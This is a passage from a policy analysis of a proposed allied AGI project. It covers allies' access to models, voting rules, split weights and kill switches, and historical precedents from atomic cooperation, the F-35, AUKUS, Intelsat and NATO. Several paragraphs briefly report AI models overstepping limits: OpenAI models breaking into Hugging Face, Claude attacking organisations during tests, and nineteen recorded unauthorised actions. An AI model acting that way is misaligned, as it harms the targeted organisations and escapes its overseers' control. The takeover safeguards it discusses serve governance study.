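The draft also leaves "deploy" undefined. Developers get a lot of value from a model before they release it, because they can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. If the project did this inside its own data centres, members might never vote on it, and their governments would have no right to use the model in the meantime. In a fast intelligence explosion, the project's best models could spend most of their useful lives unreleased.

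Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, but hosting a data centre wouldn't entitle a country to run anything on it. The kill switches and split weights appear only in MacAskill's summary of the proposal, not in the treaty text. Both are mainly protections against an American takeover, and neither would let an ally use a model independently.

This leaves the chips as the only technology promised to members but not to outsiders. The draft gives Nvidia's H100 as an example of a frontier chip but sets no quantity, price or delivery priority. Access could still be valuable, because a country with its own chips can run open-weight models, and the draft lets members train models of up to 10²⁷ operations without asking the project. A run of that size would need about 79,000 H100s for a year at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, roughly seven times the computing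 time that the seven countries behind the European Future AI Initiative plan to contribute annually. A member could therefore build a respectable fallback model if it could pay for both the model and its share of the project.

MacAskill's priorities probably explain the gap. His ranked list of aims includes a short-term monopoly on AGI development, preventing any one country from controlling superintelligence, and giving outsiders a reason to behave well. Members' access to the technology isn't on the list. The draft also doesn't take up the idea in Forethought's 2025 Intelsat study of giving a few founders full access. MacAskill says his specifics are almost certainly off-base, so an ally could reasonably treat the omission as negotiable.

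### Britain and the atomic bomb

Better wording might not be enough, as Britain found after the Second World War. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, promised full exchange between scientists working on the same research. For the large plants that would make the bomb material, it promised only the information that a joint committee approved case by case to speed up the project. Churchill also let the American president set the terms for any commercial benefits after the war. The promise was therefore weakest on the industrial know-how Britain would need to build its own plants.

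Later promises were broader. In 1944 the two leaders agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

The memorandum lost its force within months, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson. Britain announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American help. American officials were reluctant to help with such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also said that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, which might upset talks on international control of atomic energy. Prime Minister Attlee complained that Washington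 cooperated readily on uranium, which benefited the United States, but much less where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science and that he hadn't understood it to mean anything more.

Congress then made the dispute largely irrelevant. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred sharing even industrial information until there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its use for destruction. Congress had never approved the Quebec Agreement, a secret arrangement between two leaders. A version of the ban is still law. The US Code's *Policy of Commission* forbids exchanging restricted atomic data with other nations except under specific legal authority, so sharing with Britain is an exception.

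Britain had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946 it received half of all newly allocated ore, more than it could use, while the United States was running short. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement. The United States got most of the ore, and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson acknowledges that even then the United States shared less than Britain wanted. This is discouraging for allies who hope to trade chip-making machines for AI, because Britain gave up a scarce material for access that American law could still limit.

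Congress relaxed the ban slightly in October 1951, when *Public Law 235* (1951) let the United States share some restricted data with other nations if the president made the necessary determination. But Britain had already decided in 1947 to build a bomb by itself. It tested one in 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. The United States agreed to share weapon designs in July 1958, twelve years after the 1946 act, once Britain had shown that it could develop its own. The preamble to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959) cites both countries' "substantial progress" on atomic weapons.

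Under the 1958 agreement, the United States and Britain would each share weapon information that it judged necessary to improve the other's designs, and the United States would sell Britain a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years. The agreement excluded finished weapons. An amendment in 1959 let Britain buy weapon parts other than warheads, according to *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)* in Hansard, the record of the British parliament. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls the agreement the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country. The two governments have amended it ten times, and in 2024 they removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, as IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports.

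An AGI treaty could copy the 1958 agreement's rules on notice. Either country could end the exchange of information unilaterally only after ten years, or at the end of a later five-year term, and had to give a year's notice. By contrast, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models took effect the day it was issued. But the 1958 agreement lets each side withhold anything it considers an unreasonable risk to its security, so the notice period protects the agreement as a whole but does not guarantee any particular transfer. Approval by Congress would make an AGI treaty more durable than the wartime promises were, although American courts follow a later statute when it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

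Britain's scientists came home from the wartime project with what they had learned. William Penney, who led the design of the bomb Britain built after 1947, had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. MacAskill's draft doesn't reserve places for members' engineers. It also bars members from training models above the 10²⁷ limit without approval, so an ally that Washington shut out couldn't build its own such models while it remained a member, as Britain had built its own bomb.

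### Fighter jets and submarines

Belfield takes the F-35 programme as his model for AI. It is a tiered partnership in which allies receive the finished aircraft. But he says that their access is limited, while the United States has first access to the aircraft's advanced capabilities and gains the most from them.

The limits are clearest in software. Britain, the only partner in the top tier, threatened to leave the programme in 2006 unless it got enough technology to operate and maintain the aircraft independently. It stayed after receiving assurances, but in 2009 the Pentagon made clear that no partner would receive the source code, the human-readable instructions engineers need to change a program. American engineers would write the upgrades for everyone. Britain and Australia help run a laboratory at an air base in Florida that prepares the data files their jets use to recognise threats,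 so they can adapt the aircraft in some ways but cannot rewrite its software.

Turkey lost access to the F-35 altogether. It had joined the programme in 2002, planned to buy about 100 jets and made more than 900 of their parts. In July 2019 it began receiving the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and the United States removed it from the programme within days. American officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey had paid more than a billion dollars by then, and its first jets stayed in the United States.

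The security concern was real, and Turkey had plenty of warning. But the case weakens the idea that supplying essential parts makes an ally safe from expulsion. The Pentagon expected to spend only around half a billion dollars to find other suppliers, which is little for a programme of this size. ASML would be far harder to replace than a maker of aircraft parts, so the Netherlands would start from a stronger position than Turkey did. MacAskill's draft has no procedure for expelling a member, though it treats "enforcement" of the project's agreements as a major decision, and enforcement might include expulsion.

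Britain and Australia have had more success with AUKUS, their 2021 security partnership with the United States. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), American companies normally need a government licence to send military technology abroad. In August 2024 the State Department determined that both partners had export controls comparable to those of the United States, and from September, approved users in the three countries could exchange much of this technology without a licence. This change in the law shows that Washington can open its rules to a small group of allies.

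The AUKUS exemption took three years, and Britain and Australia had to change their laws too. Australia made it an offence to pass certain military technology to foreigners without a permit, with exceptions for Britain and the United States. The exemption leaves out a list of the most sensitive technologies, which still need a licence. It also covers only arms exports. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models came from the Commerce Department, which runs a separate system, so AUKUS did not protect British and Australian users.

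AUKUS also includes nuclear-powered submarines for Australia. Their reactors will arrive as sealed units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life, and Australia has agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Australia will be able to run the reactors for decades but not open them or make more. An AI project could in principle similarly give an ally a model that it can run on its own soil but can't copy.

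### What Intelsat couldn't get

Even Intelsat, a commercial venture, ran into the same export rules. The American military built its own classified satellite systems alongside Intelsat's. According to the 2025 Forethought study, ITAR made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from those systems, partly because Intelsat was an international organisation. An American contractor could work for both the Pentagon and Intelsat, but it couldn't freely share what it learned from one with the other.

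The United States was also careful not to help its partners build rival systems. According to Forethought, a 1965 presidential directive barred non-Intelsat communications satellites from being launched from the United States. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Intelsat gave allies the working telephone and television network they most needed, because they could use it without understanding the technology, but it did much less to give them the means to leave.

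AGI would make the division between civil and military information harder to maintain. A communications satellite and a missile-warning satellite are separate machines, whereas one AI model can both diagnose a disease and find weaknesses in a power grid. If the American government classified a general-purpose model because it could be used in cyberattacks, allied hospitals would also lose access to its medical abilities.

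### Why sharing and security conflict

Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and they need to steal only one copy to obtain the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine founding members held a full copy, and each copy had a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be about 17 percent a year.

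The usual protections against theft also shut allies out. Belfield cites five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, the top two of which are meant to stop determined governments. In September 2024 he wrote that no AI company had reached even the third. Reaching the top would require background checks, windowless secure rooms, limits on foreign travel and, at many government sites, a rule that staff must be citizens or even native-born. That rule might exclude allied engineers however trustworthy they were. Belfield also proposes that American security agencies guard the shared clusters on American soil, which would leave allies with only remote access.

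The atomic project is evidence for both sides of this argument. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and his arrest in 1950 helped end talks on restoring cooperation. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the same laboratory, was also a Soviet spy, so excluding the British would have stopped only one of the two leaks. If American AI companies can't yet keep a foreign government out of their systems, allied membership adds less risk than it would to an otherwise secure project.

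Sharing access may also reduce the motive to steal the model's weights. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit from the project partly so that they have less reason to take the weights, and the same should apply to members. A government that can already use the best model has little need to steal it and would have something to lose if a rival did. This does not reduce the threat of theft by China or Russia, which worries American officials most.

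### What an ally could do alone

The proposals for managing this conflict differ most in what they would leave an ally with if the United States stopped cooperating:

| Arrangement | What the ally would have | What it could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An account on somebody else's machines | Nothing with the model |
| Split weights | One encrypted part of the model | Nothing, unless enough other founders joined it |
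| An older or narrower model | A full copy of a weaker system | Run and adapt it indefinitely, without updates |
| A sealed copy | A model it can run but not read | Keep running it, unless the chips need outside approval |
| Full access for a small first tier | Weights, code and trained staff | Run, change and perhaps improve the model |

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which gives another country something valuable without changing the balance of power much, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. Hosted access is benefit-sharing, because the supplier stays in control, while unmonitored access to the best models is power-sharing. Justen thinks the United States may have to share some power if it wants another country to give up something important, such as its own advanced AI programme. Under MacAskill's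 draft, members would give up their largest training runs, so on this view the access terms they would get in return are too weak.

Hosted access is the easiest arrangement for Washington to accept, and for ordinary work it might be all an ally needs. As a variation, Justen suggests sharing computing power that can run existing models but can't train new ones. This would help allies that are short of chips, but they would still need a model to run.

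Partial sharing would give allies a fallback without exposing the best system. Justen suggests sharing models that are one to three generations old, or narrow ones built for purposes such as healthcare. If the United States kept its newest models secret, an older one might still be better than anything on sale. Partial sharing seems the most practical way to give an ally its own copy, because a thief would gain much less by stealing it. Like any fallback, the shared model would be least useful in cyber defence.

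A sealed copy would need hardware that hasn't yet been proven for this purpose. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that hide their contents from the machine's owner, are common in ordinary processors but were rare in the most advanced AI chips when Belfield wrote in 2024. He also describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly issues them a digital certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could slow or stop the model wherever it was. If the United States issued them, a sealed copy on an ally's soil would be little better than an account on a model hosted in the United States. An ally would want a certificate that lasted at least a year, or one that several founders could renew without the United States.

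Only the small first tier would get full access to the technology. The narrowest option that Forethought considers is the Five Eyes alone. Washington would find the other members easiest to trust, but the group would leave out the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose factories the United States needs most. Those four countries might therefore supply the equipment while only the Five Eyes had the models, an arrangement the four would have good reason to refuse.

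Allies could instead ask for a clause letting every founding government use a model, through secure hosted access, from the day any other member government did. This would prevent a repeat of September 2026, when American organisations had Mythos 5.1 and British testers didn't. It would also add less risk of theft than sharing the weights, which would stay where they were. Allies couldn't claim access to a secret model without knowing it existed, so they would also need their own engineers working inside the project.

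## Whether allied votes would constrain the United States

A promise of access means little if the United States can change or ignore it without any ally's consent. MacAskill's design gives allies votes on major decisions and physical controls to back up those votes. How much influence this would add depends partly on how much allies already have.

### The influence allies have without a project

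The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that inadequate safeguards can cost a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

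About three weeks after these powers took effect, the office sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some developers how they secure their models, who outside the company evaluates them and how they monitor them after release. It also wrote to more than thirty companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

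In October the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models during the summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches, and some think it covers only models already on the market (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

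So far the Act has changed what developers must report to the EU more than how they build models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reporting serious incidents and correcting the causes. But the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Formal investigations might begin in December or January, and could increase tensions with Washington. Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

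The Commission has enforced the Digital Markets Act more firmly. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the act, and in September Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results. This shows that European regulators can change an American product, although search results are much easier to change for one market than the training of a model.

Britain's AI Security Institute influences developers by finding problems before the public does. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had strengthened safeguards that British and American government testers had got past. In 2026 the institute recorded nineteen cases of models taking unauthorised action against real systems or people, across ten evaluation runs. Developers have good reason to fix such problems, but the institute can't order them to delay a release.

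The Paris call of November 2026 is weaker still. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies among the signatories. The US government and Google aren't on the list, though they can still sign. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Outsiders could easily check whether they had done so, but after a month it is too early to expect much. The signatories also promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". For an American developer these presumably include American authorities, so the promise gives France or Canada little new power over it.

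These measures all apply to companies. If the US government decided to withhold a model or give it to the armed forces, neither British testers nor the Paris signatories could stop it. Shares and votes in a joint project would, at least formally, give allies a say in its decisions.

### How voting worked in Intelsat

The United States began with 61 percent of the votes in Intelsat. The annex to the 1964 agreement in the UK Foreign Office edition lists 61.0, as does *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. Forethought's 2025 study gives 60.1 percent, probably because two digits were swapped.

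A starting share of 61 percent is also more consistent with the minimum of 50.5 percent that Forethought reports. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 percent of the votes in total, and every original member's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States would keep at least 83 percent of its original share. If it started with 61 percent of the votes, it would keep at least 50.6 percent. If it started with 60.1 percent, it could fall to 49.9 percent and lose its majority.

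The Americans could win ordinary votes alone, but they couldn't hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required members with another 8.5 points. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the support of members with at least 12.5 points in addition to the American vote. These included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, the price of using the system, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's pay as manager. The opening votes were as follows:

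| Member or group | Votes (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

Even with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States still needed 4 points from Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could each supply. So the three large European countries could block an important decision only if they voted together and most of the smaller ones voted with them.

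After sixty days without agreement, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 for the choice of satellite for global coverage and for particular budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the system working. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so with the support of all three, the United States could then go ahead even if every European government objected. This would have become harder as new members joined and the three countries' combined share shrank, to about 7.1 points at the lowest. Decisions on prices and COMSAT's pay always needed the full 12.5 points.

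It is hard to tell how much these rules constrained the United States. Forethought says most decisions were unanimous, but that could mean the United States compromised before voting or that allies gave way because they expected to lose. The United States got the geostationary satellite system it wanted. Allies had some protection besides their votes. Legal disputes were to go to an impartial tribunal, and changes to the operating agreement needed approval from two thirds of the signatories, with each counting equally.

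Allies gained much more influence in 1973 under the permanent rules set out in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). No member's representative could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. Important decisions needed the support of at least four representatives with two thirds of the votes, so a country with 40 percent needed at least three partners who together held almost 27 percent.

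The United States also lost its power to block decisions alone. A proposal could pass without two thirds of the votes if all but three representatives supported it. On a board of twenty, seventeen could overrule the United States and two others. It took allies eight and a half years from the interim agreement to win these changes.

### The votes in Intelsat for AGI

In MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the eight other founders would share 15 percent, and countries in good standing would share 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages, partly to companies, which wouldn't get votes. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes.

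The draft doesn't make clear whether the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. If shares without votes don't count towards the total, the possibilities are:

| Who votes | Total voting points | US share of the vote | Does the US have two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and holders of the reserved shares | 77 | 67.5% | Yes, narrowly |
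| Both groups, plus governments that buy all 23 points for sale | 100 | 52% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |

The United States would lose its two-thirds majority once there were more than 78 voting points, because its 52 points are two thirds of 78. To pass that total, governments would have to buy just over 1 of the 23 points for sale if the reserved shares carried votes, and more than 11 if they didn't. Sales to companies wouldn't count toward this, so the result would depend on who had money to invest.

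Even then, the other founders might have little power. If all the shares carried votes, non-founding governments would hold 33% of the vote, and the United States would need less than half of that to reach a two-thirds majority. It could outvote all eight founding allies by winning over a few wealthy investors and some holders of the reserved shares.

The result would be almost the opposite if a major decision needed two thirds of all equity, including shares that nobody could vote. The threshold would then be 66.7 points, and if only the founders could vote, they would have 67 between them. The United States would therefore need the support of every founder with more than a third of a point. The treaty's rule for counting non-voting shares could thus determine whether an ally had a veto or almost no influence. Under either rule, allies could never pass anything against American opposition,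 because all the other shareholders together would have at most 48 points.

MacAskill's main text adds a much better protection by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision. With nine founders, this means six, so the United States would need the votes of five of its eight allies, and any four could block it. The other four Five Eyes countries could block a decision together, as could the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

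This would put allies in a stronger position than Europe had in Intelsat in 1964. Each country's consent would count equally, regardless of how much it invested, so New Zealand's would count as much as Japan's. That matters because a small founder might not have a seat on the board, which is for countries with more than 1 percent of the investment.

The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, since the draft is meant to spell out the same proposal, but it would be a serious one. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so if only the founders voted at first, the United States could amend the treaty alone and remove any other protection the allies had negotiated. Allies would need the treaty to include the founders' consent rule and apply it to amendments.

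### What a veto would and wouldn't do

The draft lists nine kinds of major decision. If four founders could block each of them, the effects would differ:

| Major decision | If allies block it |
|---|---|
| Which company develops the AI | The project can't hire that company |
| Limits on how the AI should behave and whom it should serve | The limits don't take effect |
| When to deploy a model | The model stays unreleased |
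| When to release a model's weights | The weights stay secret |
| Whether to pass intellectual property to a company | The project keeps it |
| Whether to exclude a willing applicant | The applicant can join |
| Whether an outside country is in good standing | Unclear, because the draft sets no default |
| Amendments to the treaty | The treaty stays as it is |
| Enforcement of the project's agreements | Nobody enforces them |

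An ally could use a veto to block changes it opposes, such as an early release or an amendment that reduced allied rights. A veto is much less useful when allies need something to happen. MacAskill wants limits that prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, but the United States could veto those limits. It could also veto enforcement against itself if it broke the agreement.

Allies could deal with both problems before signing. They could write the loyalty limits into the treaty, so that the United States could not remove those limits without their consent. They could also stop a member from voting on its own alleged violation. The draft has no tribunal, but allies could create one to settle such disputes, as Intelsat's founders planned to do.

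The constraint on the United States would also depend on who decides whether a decision is major. Under the permanent Intelsat agreement, the chairman ruled on whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two thirds of the representatives present, with one vote each, could overrule him. MacAskill's draft has no such procedure. The United States might say that giving a new model to its own intelligence agencies was testing, which needed no special vote, while allies called it deployment. The United States would win that dispute if an ordinary majority settled it.

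Starting or stopping a training run isn't on the list. Allies could influence these decisions through the project's responsible scaling policy, a set of rules about which safeguards a developer needs before building more capable systems. Members would have to approve this policy by two thirds of the votes. The draft doesn't say who would judge whether the project was following it, so the American majority might decide that too.

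### Split weights, kill switches and data centres abroad

The United States might ignore a vote it had lost. To guard against this, MacAskill's proposal would split the weights so that six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with detailed notes, suggests doing this with a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

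Suppose any two people should be able to recover a secret together. The method makes the secret the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each person a different point on the line. Two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six people, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. The project would probably split the short digital key that unlocks the weights, since the weights themselves are enormous.

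This would protect a model well in storage but much less while it is running. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, so once six founders had agreed to start a model, whoever controlled the data centre could try to copy the decrypted weights. Secure hardware might make copying harder. Cryptographic methods can also compute on data without decrypting it, but they are still much too slow for a frontier model.

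If an American company did the training, its engineers would still know how to make the weights after they were split, and could probably build a similar model with enough American chips. That would break the treaty, but these safeguards are meant for the case in which the United States breaks it.

MacAskill doesn't say whether the leader of one founding country could use the shared kill switches alone. If one leader could, a panicked government, or somebody who had hacked its controls, could shut down the whole project. If several leaders had to agree, they might act too late. He accepts that the United States plausibly wouldn't tolerate shared switches at all.

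He also mentions an alternative suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fraction of the project's chips and could destroy only those. The United States might accept this more readily, but it is a weaker deterrent, because if the allies destroyed all their chips, only the United States would have any left.

A kill switch in Texas would also be surrounded by American guards, so the United States could disconnect it before openly breaking the agreement. The certificate-dependent chips that Belfield describes would be safer, with six founders renewing their permission every week. Seizing the building would then give the United States at most a week of use, unless it could alter the chips. But any four allies could stop the project by withholding permission during an unrelated trade dispute.

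Data centres abroad are a simpler protection, because allied governments could cut the electricity to their half of the computing power. The United States would have to use force or serious economic pressure to stop them. But cutting the power would only slow an American takeover. Research that depended only on computing power and took six months with all the chips would take a year with half of them. The extra six months would make a big difference only if other countries could catch up in that time.

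Forethought's 2025 study leaves open whether members could enforce their commitments after one of them had gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the others could no longer resist it. Probably none of these safeguards would then hold for long. A government with vastly superior AI might hack the chips' controls, replace the computing power it had lost, or make retaliation by its allies hopeless.

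The safeguards could still be useful before the United States had such a lead. To get it against its allies' wishes, the United States might first have to copy the weights or disable the switches, either of which would be a warning. Allied engineers would need to be inside the data centres to notice. Their governments would then have to be willing to shut down an extremely valuable project over something that American officials might explain as a technical fault. If American staff took over gradually, there might never be an obvious moment to act.

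MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted. If so, allied votes and supplies would constrain the United States for longer, because it would take longer to stop needing allies. But a takeover by one country would also be less likely in the first place.

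### The comparison with NATO's nuclear weapons

America's NATO allies have long had a voice in American nuclear policy without controlling American weapons. Every NATO member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO set up in 1966 to discuss nuclear policy. The group works by consensus. The United States stores nuclear bombs in several European countries, and some of those countries train their own pilots to drop them. Under NATO's procedures, a mission to drop one would need the group's approval as well as the American president's authorisation. But the United States keeps custody of the bombs, and the president can order the use of American missiles elsewhere without the group's approval.

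Consultation is also weakest in an emergency. In 1962 the United States promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances permitted. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, it raised the alert level of its forces around the world, including nuclear forces, without consulting NATO. An AI project could face the same problem if American officials thought they had only hours to respond to a new model that seemed dangerous or a rival that was about to overtake the project.

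Some allies have had physical control over particular weapons. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles, and launching one required a British officer and an American officer each to turn a key. This gave Britain a veto over those missiles but not over the rest of the American arsenal. Shared kill switches would have the same limit, because they would cover the project's data centres but not the many other chips owned by American companies and agencies. MacAskill's draft restricts the training of large models outside the project, but a copied model could run on those chips without being trained again.

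The United States also considered sharing nuclear weapons more fully. In the early 1960s it proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships that NATO members would own together and operate with mixed crews, but it intended to keep a veto over firing the missiles. The allies disagreed about the fleet's value, and President Johnson stopped pressing for it in late 1964. NATO turned to consultation instead. MacAskill's founders' consent rule would give allies more say than NATO does, because four of them could refuse to deploy a model that the United States wanted to release.

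Allies have had more influence over nuclear decisions when the United States needed their territory. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in five European countries. The Dutch government, which faced strong opposition at home, put off agreeing to host its share until 1985, and a treaty with the Soviet Union banned the missiles before any arrived in the Netherlands. A country that hosted part of an AGI project could similarly delay a new data centre on its territory, even if the other members had outvoted it.

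## Whether allies could get the United States to agree

MacAskill's proposal depends on the United States accepting limits on its own power over AGI. The reasons he gives American officials for accepting them are what allies could contribute and what they could threaten to withhold.

### What Washington would gain

MacAskill's first reason for the United States to agree is that allies would share the costs. But the eight founding allies would provide only $150 billion of every trillion dollars, equal to about eleven weeks of 2026 capital spending by the five biggest American investors. The US government also sponsors no AGI project of its own, so it has no existing costs for allies to share. Joining on MacAskill's terms would commit it to paying $520 billion of every trillion, unless a private company held the American stake, as COMSAT did in Intelsat.

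Cost-sharing would matter more if training cost more than companies could raise. Belfield expects governments to borrow for a project of this size. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that sharing the debt among several countries might make borrowing cheaper, because lenders would be less exposed to one large bet. If the project's training runs were ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, a single run could cost $10 trillion by the end of the decade. MacAskill admits that spending this much might be politically very difficult even for governments.

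Allies could also contribute researchers. MacAskill thinks foreign researchers may become nervous about building AGI that would leave their own countries powerless. He also thinks an international project would more easily recruit the best Americans and get them to accept strict security rules. American companies currently hire from all over the world without a treaty. The June export order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so officials were apparently willing to disrupt their work.

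Washington's best reason to include allies is probably their role in the chip supply chain, which it can't quickly replace. MacAskill suggests that allies could give the project priority for advanced chips, perhaps sell the best ones only to the project, and help persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production. But American companies already buy most of what they need, and the Netherlands already restricts sales to China under American pressure. A treaty would mainly guarantee that this continued, and perhaps lead to more factories.

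The argument from legitimacy is partly about China, which Belfield thinks would have less reason to fear an allied project than a purely American one. MacAskill adds that allied oversight would guard against too much power in one place. That might appeal to American voters worried about a future president, but the treaty would limit the power of the officials who would have to agree to it.

Belfield also expects a joint project to have a larger lead over its rivals. But much of that gain would come from combining the chips and researchers of competing American companies, which the United States could do without allies. It currently gets most of the benefits on MacAskill's list without giving anyone a vote.

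### ASML as a test of allied leverage

In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill lists threats that allies could make against the United States, though most allies would not want to use all of them. They could stop supplying chips and chip-making equipment, supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. He also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He accepts that many of these are far from likely now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it.

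The best-known threat involves ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Every leading-edge processor made for Nvidia, AMD and Apple depends on ASML's equipment (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The Dutch government could say it would stop ASML's exports until the United States agreed to a joint project.

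The Netherlands would make the decision, because export control is a national power under EU law. It would still want European support, since the United States could retaliate against it alone. Casteels says Washington prefers to deal with one government at a time. The Anti-Coercion Instrument allows the EU to answer economic pressure with measures such as tariffs. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* describes an earlier motion by a Dutch politician, Dassen, to use the instrument against American limits on ASML's exports. But because the instrument is for resisting coercion, it would be hard to invoke in support of a Dutch embargo meant to win votes in an AI project.

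European countries also failed to unite when the Dutch came under American pressure in 2023. According to van der Lugt's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024), the largest EU countries were more worried about what American subsidies would do to their carmakers, and they saw ASML as something to trade for help with that problem.

A Dutch ban on exports to the United States would also do little to reduce America's supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs its chips in America, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, and Belfield reports that TSMC plans to keep its leading production there. To reduce American supply substantially, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC, ASML's largest customer. This would hurt Taiwan first, then everyone else who buys its chips, including Europeans.

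A halt in the supply of new machines would also take time to have an effect, because existing machines would go on printing chips and a new machine takes months to install and bring into full production. It would first slow the growth of chip output. If output was due to rise by half over a year and all of the increase needed new machines, a halt would eventually leave buyers with two thirds of what they had planned for. That would be a serious loss to companies competing to build data centres, and ASML already can't meet demand, so customers have few spare machines.

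Stopping repairs and spare parts would do more damage, because output would fall rather than just stop growing. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives an estimate that, without ASML's servicing, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. Factories in Taiwan or Arizona might do better or worse, since they use more advanced machines. But if the estimate is roughly right for them too, the United States would have about a year to make the Dutch back down.

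### What Washington could do in return

Washington could start by barring exports of the light source inside each EUV machine, which ASML develops and builds in San Diego, in a division that grew out of the American firm Cymer. Without it, ASML couldn't complete new machines for anyone. Normally this would be self-defeating, because American companies need the chips made with these machines. But if the Dutch had already stopped deliveries to TSMC and the United States, Washington would have much less to lose.

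Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States also claims control over goods made abroad if they rely on American technology or software. It normally exempts foreign products with less than 25 percent American content, but in October 2023 it lowered that threshold to zero for some of ASML's machines. Van der Lugt describes this as overruling the Dutch government, which had set its own limits four months earlier.

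These laws can block ASML's sales to a country but can't compel them, so they are better suited to stopping the second threat on MacAskill's list, supplying China. That threat would otherwise be attractive because ASML would gain customers by carrying it out. In Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, Umair Ghori argues that leverage would shift overnight if the Dutch even signalled that their controls on China were conditional.

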